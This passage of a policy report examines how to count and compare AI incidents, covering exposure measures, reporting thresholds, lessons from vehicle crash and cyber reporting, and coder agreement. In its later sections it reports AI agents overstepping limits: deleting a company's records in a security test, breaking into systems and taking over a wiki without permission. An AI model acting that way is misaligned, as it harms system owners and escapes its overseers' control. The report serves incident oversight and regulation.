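Incident counts rise with use. At Microsoft, generative-AI incidents rose nearly tenfold after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, and Chen and colleagues attribute this to the millions of new users the GPT models attracted. They withheld the counts and gave no usage figures, so readers can't calculate whether the services became more or less reliable per user.

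An exposure measure must rise with the opportunity for harm, and companies must all be able to count it the same way. Each obvious candidate has a serious weakness.

| Measure | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Easy to understand, and some figures are public | Someone who asks one question counts as much as someone who talks all day |
| Conversations | Each is a separate occasion for harm, rather like a car trip | Lengths vary enormously, and a companion chatbot may have one endless conversation with each user |
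| Tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write) | Computers can count them exactly | A long-winded model looks safer than a brief one that does the same harm |
| Tasks | Close to what people want from an agent | Renaming a file and rebuilding a database each count as one |
| Agent hours | Suits long jobs and many agents working at once | A faster agent can do more damage in an hour |

Tokens are easy to count, but measuring incidents per token would be like measuring crashes per gallon of gasoline. If two cars crashed equally often per mile, the one that burned twice as much fuel would appear twice as safe.

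The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between two products. Suppose a homework helper has 10 million users and 50 million conversations a year, while a companion chatbot has 2 million users and 200 million conversations. Each has 100 reportable events a year. The companion chatbot has five times as many events per user (50 per million against 10) but a quarter as many per conversation (0.5 per million against 2). Both comparisons are correct, but a parent deciding whether to let a child use either product would care more about the rate per user, while an engineer testing a change to the model would care more about the rate per conversation.

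Miles driven is also an imperfect measure, because city miles differ from freeway miles and a mile in an empty robotaxi can't injure a passenger. Researchers partly solve this by comparing similar driving, and comparisons of AI systems need the same kind of restriction. For self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues count only conversations in which someone seeks support for it. If they divided by all conversations, a chatbot used mostly for coding would look very safe however badly it treated its few suicidal users.

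They found no public source with a complete count of such conversations, so they estimated one from ChatGPT's user numbers. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and 850 million by December 2025. They combined these figures with ChatGPT's share of chatbot traffic and the share of its users in the United States, and estimated that the country had 243 million weekly chatbot users by the end of 2025. Applying OpenAI's 0.15% gives about 365,000 relevant conversations a week. But the 0.15% is a share of users, so a person who returned every night would count once. As of May 2026, Google had published no equivalent figure for Gemini, the second most used chatbot.

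Figures for agents can be even harder to compare. Anthropic found three break-ins when it reviewed 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. Schwab and colleagues report that in ten evaluation runs, the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of agents acting against real systems or people without permission. The institute's rate per run was about 90,000 times Anthropic's, but the tests differed, and "run" almost certainly means different things to the two organizations.

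The best measure of use is probably the number of conversations on the relevant subject for chatbots, and the number of tasks of a defined type for agents. There may be no usable measure for published weights. A count of downloads would not distinguish a copy that sits unused on a laptop from one that runs a service with a million customers.

### Why counting use isn't enough

Suppose developers A and B use the same threshold and report every qualifying event they notice. A's chatbot is ten times as popular as B's, but B's is five times as dangerous per conversation. A also monitors its system much more closely.

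| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 million | 10 million |
| Reportable events per million conversations | 1 | 5 |
| Reportable events | 100 | 50 |
| Share noticed | 50% | 10% |
| Reports filed | 50 | 5 |
| Reports per million conversations | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The raw counts make company A look ten times as bad as company B. Dividing by the number of conversations makes the two look equally safe, but B's true rate is five times A's. The difference disappears because B misses so many incidents through poor monitoring.

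If B then improved its monitoring until it noticed half of its events, as A does, it would file 25 reports instead of 5. The public would see a fivefold increase in reports even though B's product had not changed. A could lower its count by moving customers to zero retention, because it would then notice fewer events. Companies have other reasons to offer zero retention, since banks and hospitals ask for it, but offering it would also improve their position in a ranking based on reports.

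One response is to reduce what a company risks by reporting an incident. Schwab and colleagues found that only India, of the twenty jurisdictions they studied, deliberately separates reporting from punishment, both in its plans for a national AI incident database and in recommendations for financial companies. Separating the two would remove the fear of a fine but not of bad publicity.

A company can also estimate how many events it misses if it has two separate ways of finding them. Suppose its monitors detect 60 events and users complain about 40, with 20 events on both lists. Users complained about a third of the events the monitors found. If they also complained about a third of all events, there were 120 in total, and the company knows of 80. This method, which epidemiologists call capture-recapture, assumes that the two lists are independent, and often they aren't. Shocking cases tend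 to end up on both lists and subtle ones on neither, so the true total would probably be higher than 120. Even so, a rough estimate of the share noticed would be more useful than a count alone.

### Estimating harm and use separately

Mengesha and colleagues offer a more general method for working with incomplete figures. An analyst begins with a question that specifies who or what is at risk (the subject), what exposes them to harm (the opportunity), which harm to count (the risk event) and over what period (the timeframe). One such question is "How many incidents with injury or property damage do autonomous vehicles have per million miles on US public roads each year?"

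The analyst then estimates the harm and the exposure separately for two periods, using the best evidence available for each:

1. A direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as official crash reports.
2. An estimate that combines several partial sources, such as user numbers and surveys.
3. A range from experts, if no public figures support even a rough estimate.
4. No estimate at all, if the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

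The result is only as reliable as the weaker of the two estimates. If both estimates exist and the trends are clear enough, the analyst can say whether use is growing and whether harm per use is rising or falling; otherwise the answer is "unclassifiable".

For autonomous vehicles, Mengesha and colleagues took the incident counts of 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025 directly from NHTSA's records. NHTSA doesn't collect mileage, so they used trade-association figures and Waymo's announcements to estimate about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. The number of incidents nearly doubled, but the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.5 per million miles.

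Some of that fall may come from the higher threshold for reporting minor crashes that NHTSA introduced in June 2025. To explain the whole fall, the change would need to have removed about 740 crashes from the 2025 figures, which seems a lot for half a year. The fall is therefore probably real, but its size is doubtful.

Mengesha and colleagues applied the rule for abstaining to AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms and left the trend unclassified. Verizon's yearly reports on data breaches recorded 117 breaches at such firms in one period and 50 in the next, but breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300, most entries didn't give the size of the firm, and no source recorded which attacks had used AI. The researchers couldn't classify deepfake scams either, since there is no good measure of exposure when attackers don't announce how often they try.

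The method is better suited to tracking one type of harm over time than to comparing companies. If a developer notices a tenth of its reportable events every year, its count still rises and falls with the true number. But A and B notice different shares, so the difference between their counts may not reflect the difference in actual events. Even one company's share may change from year to year. When Anthropic began keeping business customers' data for 30 days, it could presumably detect more misuse than before, and it may see less again as warnings start going to customers instead. A change in its number of reports over that period could come entirely from changes in where the logs were kept.

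## How could a shared AI reporting threshold be built?

Regulators who want comparable AI incident reports could set a shared threshold in at least four ways. They can combine these designs, and the last one in the table is closest to the police-reportable crash.

| Design | What becomes comparable | What it misses | What it costs | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One legal definition, copied everywhere | Duties and deadlines, on paper | Whatever the original definition left out | Little at first, but every amendment needs several legislatures | Read the vague terms narrowly |
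| A low bar, with severity graded afterwards | Counts at any cutoff above the bar | Events nobody noticed | Many reports to write and read | File vague reports that look minor |
| A high bar, for grave harm only | Deaths and other harm that is hard to miss | Nearly everything else | Few reports, but long investigations | Dispute that the AI caused the harm |
| A separate bar for each type of harm | Counts within each type | Types for which nobody has written a bar | Writing and testing each bar, and paying independent coders | Keep no record of the facts that trigger a report |

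### One definition everywhere

Copying a definition is easy, and California, New York and Illinois have already done it. But each developer still decides what the words mean, and the copies leave out whatever the original left out, such as the theft of a model's weights when nobody gets hurt.

Companies also file few reports under a copied definition where it isn't binding. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the AI provisions they mapped in twenty jurisdictions were in binding law. If a country puts the shared definition into voluntary guidance, the reports it receives will mostly show which companies are willing to report.

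In the United States, Congress could go further and replace the state rules with a federal one. NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, favors this for driverless cars. One of its aims is to supplant "an onerous patchwork of State laws and regulations", according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). NHTSA encourages states to align their crash reports with the federal ones, but isn't inclined to change its own requirements to avoid conflicts.

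A single federal rule would make it easier to compare developers, but if it replaced state rules with lower thresholds, incidents that fell between the two thresholds would no longer appear in government records. A federal minimum would avoid this, because every developer would file the same core report and states could ask for more. However, companies want a federal rule mainly to reduce paperwork, and a minimum would reduce it less than a rule that replaced the state ones.

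### What happened in cybersecurity

The US government has already tried to harmonize reports of cyber incidents. Wei and Heim count more than 45 federal requirements to report these incidents, across 22 agencies. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security proposed that agencies move toward a model definition of a reportable incident, a common deadline and a common form.

Congress had passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) the year before. It will require organizations that run critical infrastructure, such as power companies, to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The duty starts only when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) finishes a rule that sets out the details.

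CISA published a draft rule in April 2024 and missed its legal deadline of October 2025. In July 2026, SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) reported a new target date, which CISA also missed. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule went to the White House for review on October 1 and was still there on November 10. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

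The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the CIRCIA rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Many people who commented on the draft had asked for this. But a government panel heard again this year that a utility may still have to report the same incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*. Starks (2026) reported in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* that another rule, for federal contractors who handle sensitive data, is also nearly finished.

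US cyber reporting is still not harmonized, more than three years after the department's proposals. Only the 72-hour deadline has spread. The contractor rule and the AI laws in New York and Illinois also have one. A deadline in hours is easy to copy because it means the same thing to every agency, unlike a "substantial" incident.

The European Union got further with financial firms. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies one set of numerical criteria to firms in every member state. According to Gomez and colleagues, these include an incident that:

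- affects more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients
- lasts more than 24 hours
- affects two or more member states
- costs more than €100,000

Gomez and colleagues present these as a middle ground between the EU AI Act's undefined "serious" harm and California's $1 billion threshold. They are a good model for an AI threshold because a firm can check most of them against its own records.

The first criterion would work poorly for comparing companies, though, because it depends on their size. An outage that affects 50,000 clients exceeds it at a bank with 400,000 clients (12.5%) but not at one with 10 million (0.5%). That makes sense for a supervisor who wants to know whether a particular bank is in trouble. To compare AI developers, a regulator would need the same absolute threshold for all of them, and would then adjust for size by dividing the number of reported incidents by use.

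### A low bar, graded afterwards

In *AI Incidents*, Lee Dixon and Frase (2025) propose that companies should have to report both incidents and near misses. They argue that a near miss differs from an incident only in its outcome, and may show what prevented the harm. One of their examples is a driverless car that runs a stop sign at an empty intersection. They would make reporting voluntary for hazards, which are unsafe conditions that have not yet led to any event.

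If the reporting threshold is low, analysts can choose a cutoff later and use a different one for each purpose. The obvious objection is the reporting burden, but NHTSA's experience suggests that this burden depends on more than how low the threshold is.

NHTSA estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on reports under its current crash order, down from 31,319 under the previous version. The new estimate covers 9,574 reports and updates, at about two hours each. An engineer spends an hour on each one, and an engineering manager, a lawyer and a computer manager spend 20 minutes each. Some commenters questioned the estimates, but NHTSA kept them.

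The estimate fell by 39%, only partly because of the higher damage threshold. NHTSA attributes 5,639 of the 12,111 hours saved to eliminating some categories of work. It stopped requiring two companies to report the same crash when neither had anything to add, and stopped requiring updates when nothing had changed. It also expects companies to work faster after five years of practice. An AI regulator could achieve most of these savings without raising its threshold.

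NHTSA also stopped making companies file a monthly report when they had no crashes. AI regulators should be cautious about copying that, because a developer that files nothing may have had no incidents to report or may have failed to report some. A signed annual statement that there were none would take very little time, and a false statement would be easier to punish than a failure to report.

At NHTSA's figure of two hours per report, a developer with 1,000 harmful events a year would spend 2,000 hours reporting them, or roughly one full-time job. If it had to report only the 200 that were moderate or worse, it would spend 400 hours. Large developers could easily staff either. Two hours is probably too low for AI, though, because an AI developer may have to ask a customer what happened, while a robotaxi company starts with camera footage.

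The regulator's time is scarcer. If 20 developers each sent 1,000 reports a year and each report took an hour to read, the office would need about ten full-time readers. It could avoid most of that reading by asking for a one-line entry on each minor event and checking a random sample of the full records. The checks would also discourage developers from describing serious events as minor.

### Who gets to read the reports

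A low bar would also make confidentiality harder to maintain, because developers would have to send the government many more details about users and security flaws. Existing systems handle this differently. NHTSA tells companies in advance that it will publish most crash information, then releases the data every month without personal details or information that companies claim is a business secret. CISA can protect voluntarily submitted information from disclosure, according to Mascellino. The Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal for a federal AI incident system in which only government agencies could see sensitive specifications.

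Reports are probably franker when they're kept secret, but outsiders can't check a count of incidents without seeing the reports behind it. The Insurance Institute's researchers could sort the robotaxi crashes only because NHTSA had published the companies' accounts of them, though in redacted form.

A reasonable compromise would be to publish the fields needed for comparison (developer, month, type of harm, severity and amount of use) and keep the narratives private. Independent coders could read the narratives under a duty of confidentiality. The published fields would reveal more than the anonymized summaries that the state AI laws require.

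### Forms that already exist

Analysts can grade events later only if the original reports contain the facts needed to do so. Three groups have drafted forms or lists of questions for AI incidents, but none sets a threshold.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025). The framework has 29 questions, chosen from 88 candidates in four existing systems. Only seven are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI was involved, who is reporting, supporting material, the type of harm and the severity. Severity has five grades: hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster.

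A regulator could use that scale by requiring a report for anything graded "incident" or higher. But the form gives no numerical thresholds for the grades, so companies would have to decide what makes an incident "serious". The name of the AI system, its developer and the date are all optional, so a country that adopted only the mandatory questions could count incidents without knowing whose systems were involved. The framework allows countries to make more questions mandatory. The OECD's policy register entry, *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents*, lists the whole framework as non-binding.

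In their list for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lee Dixon and Frase divide severity into several factors, including how long the harm lasted, how often it happened, how many people were exposed and whether it can be remedied. They also want an independent agency to investigate incidents, because some of these facts won't be apparent when the company files its report.

Sidhu and colleagues drafted the third form, which deals best with uncertainty. A company marks its report as initial, follow-up or final, and the regulator's reference number links the versions. The company also states whether the dates, the number of people affected and the economic damage are each known, estimated or unknown.

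The form by Sidhu and colleagues also fixes some ambiguous wording. They point out that the European Commission's template has a field for an incident's "end date" but doesn't explain whether that means the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Their form instead has a field for the day the system returned to normal.

All three would need a measure of total use before anyone could calculate an incident rate. The OECD asks how widely a system is deployed, from "pilot project" to "widespread", but these categories are too coarse to divide by. Each developer would need to report its total use separately, perhaps once a quarter, which would be simpler than asking for it on every incident form.

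### Grave harm only

A high bar is easy to apply because people rarely disagree about whether someone died, and it takes little work because there are few reports. But it leaves out too many incidents for a comparison. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm. That breach would fall far short of California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion.

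A company also has a strong reason to contest each report, because reports are rare and embarrassing. Its lawyers can dispute the cause or split one catastrophe into many smaller incidents. If the company would otherwise have one report on its record, a single successful argument leaves it with none.

A high threshold would also exclude most of the early warnings, so it is better for deciding when to send investigators than for deciding what to record. A regulator could use one to trigger investigations and still collect milder incidents under another rule.

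### A separate bar for each type of harm

The crash standard sets separate thresholds for injury and damage, and this design adds thresholds for other harms. It uses objective facts where possible, and where those aren't enough to decide, it uses a written question about what a reasonable person would do.

Unauthorized access to outside computer systems would be a good type of incident to start with. Several occurred in 2026, computers usually record them, and each has an identifiable victim who may notice. The draft below is hypothetical and adapts the methods researchers used for robotaxi crashes.

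The rule would first define the event as an AI system getting into a computer, account or private database without the owner's permission. It would apply equally to tests, internal use and customers' use. All access with the same cause would count as one incident, and the report would state how many owners were affected.

Under the strict definition, the incident counts if records from either side show at least one of these:

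- The AI changed or deleted data, or ran its own code on the system.
- It copied passwords, access keys or data about identifiable people.
- It kept its access for more than 24 hours.

The list should not include whether the owner shut the system down. A cautious owner might do that after a trivial intrusion, just as robotaxi companies tow cars that have only a broken sensor.

The loose definition also includes incidents that meet none of these conditions but that a reasonable owner would have reported. Coders would receive an instruction like this:

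> Suppose a human stranger had done the same thing to this system. Would a reasonable owner who found out have reported a break-in to the authorities? Answer "yes", "maybe", "no" or "not enough information". Choose "yes" or "maybe" only if the report states a fact that supports it, and quote that fact. Ignore the developer's name, whether this happened during a test, and what the AI believed about its surroundings.

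Imagining a human stranger in the AI's place keeps coders from rating an event as more or less serious because an AI was involved. The Insurance Institute's instruction to imagine a robotaxi without its sensors or its famous name serves the same purpose. The requirement to quote comes from Jang, who had the language model copy out the words that decided each answer so that a reader could check them.

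The fourth answer, "not enough information", is a change from Jang's rubric, which counts a crash as "no" if the narrative omits the relevant facts. Under that rule, a company can lower its count by writing less. If coders can answer "not enough information", the regulator can send the report back and publish how often each developer's reports were too vague to grade.

### Trying the draft on real incidents

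The draft would cover incidents that California's law probably did not. Claude Opus 4.7 deleted a real company's records during a security test, and Claude Mythos 5's malicious software package ran on real systems. Both incidents meet the strict definition.

Anthropic's internal research model broke into a company's application and stopped when it identified the company as real. If the model didn't copy or change anything, the incident meets only the loose definition. It meets that one because most owners would report a stranger who had done the same.

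The German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over is harder to classify. Their messages changed the site, but if anyone could edit the wiki, the agents may not have needed to break in. Coders could then reasonably disagree about whether the owner had "allowed" them. A pilot would reveal ambiguous wording like this before the rule took effect.

### Checking that coders agree

Two coders who don't work for any developer would grade each report separately, without seeing the developer's name. A third would settle their disagreements. Suppose they try the rubric on 200 reports, and the regulator treats "yes" and "maybe" as reportable. (It has already sent back the reports without enough information.)

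| | Second coder: reportable | Second coder: not reportable |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: reportable | 50 | 18 |
| First coder: not reportable | 12 | 120 |

They agree on 170 reports, or 85%. But two people who answered at random would also agree fairly often. The first coder marks 34% of reports as reportable and the second marks 31%, so chance alone would produce agreement on about 56% (0.34 × 0.31 + 0.66 × 0.69). A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

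> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.56) ÷ (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.66

That is roughly twice the agreement between MIT's two experts when they graded severity. But the rubric would still fail if the regulator had decided beforehand to require 0.70. The regulator would then look at the 30 disagreements. If most were about whether an expired password counts as a password, for example, adding a sentence to the rubric might fix the problem. The coders should test the new wording on fresh reports, because they would remember their discussions of the old ones.

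Two coders can also agree and both be wrong. The regulator could slip in altered copies of some reports, as Jang did, to see whether irrelevant details change the coders' answers.

### Stating the result twice

Suppose three developers' agents each complete 50 million comparable tasks in a year, and the developers are equally good at noticing break-ins.

| Developer | Reports filed | Strict definition | Loose definition |
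|---|---|---|---|
| E | 400 | 40 | 90 |
| F | 150 | 80 | 140 |
| G | 200 | 60 | 85 |

F's agents probably did worse than E's, even though E has the most reports filed, because F has twice as many incidents as E under the strict definition and over 50% more under the loose one. Nobody can rank E and G, because G has more incidents than E under the strict definition and slightly fewer under the loose one. If a regulator published only one of the columns, the ranking readers saw would depend on which definition it chose.

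The assumption that all three notice break-ins equally well is generous. A developer could lower its strict count by keeping fewer logs, since the triggers depend on records. The regulator could treat missing logs as a trigger, but that would penalize developers whose customers have good reasons to want no data kept.

Outside evidence would help more. NHTSA checks company filings against police reports, news stories and consumer complaints. An AI regulator could also invite the owners of affected systems to report break-ins.

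Independent grading need not delay warnings. NHTSA rejected calls for someone to verify crash reports, partly because it wants the reports while the evidence is fresh. In this design, the developer would file immediately and the coders would grade the report afterwards.

### Whether it is too soon to fix a bar

Perset and colleagues argue that countries should align their reports now, because aligning them after each country has built its own system would be costly and inefficient. The slow progress in US cyber reporting supports this argument. But AI changes quickly, and a threshold written for today's chatbots and agents could fit later products badly. Sidhu and colleagues note that a classification based on the technology of a decade ago would now put most incidents under "other".

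Frequent revisions also cause problems, because reports made after each one can't be compared with those from earlier years. NHTSA kept the 30-second window in its crash order partly for this reason.

A regulator could settle early which basic facts the form must include and leave the cutoffs open to change. Whenever it changed a cutoff, it would grade one year's reports under both the old and new cutoffs, so that readers could see how much of any rise or fall came from the rule change. This works if the new cutoff is higher, but a lower one works only if the old reports already include the events it adds. Starting with a cutoff that is too low is therefore safer than starting with one that is too high.
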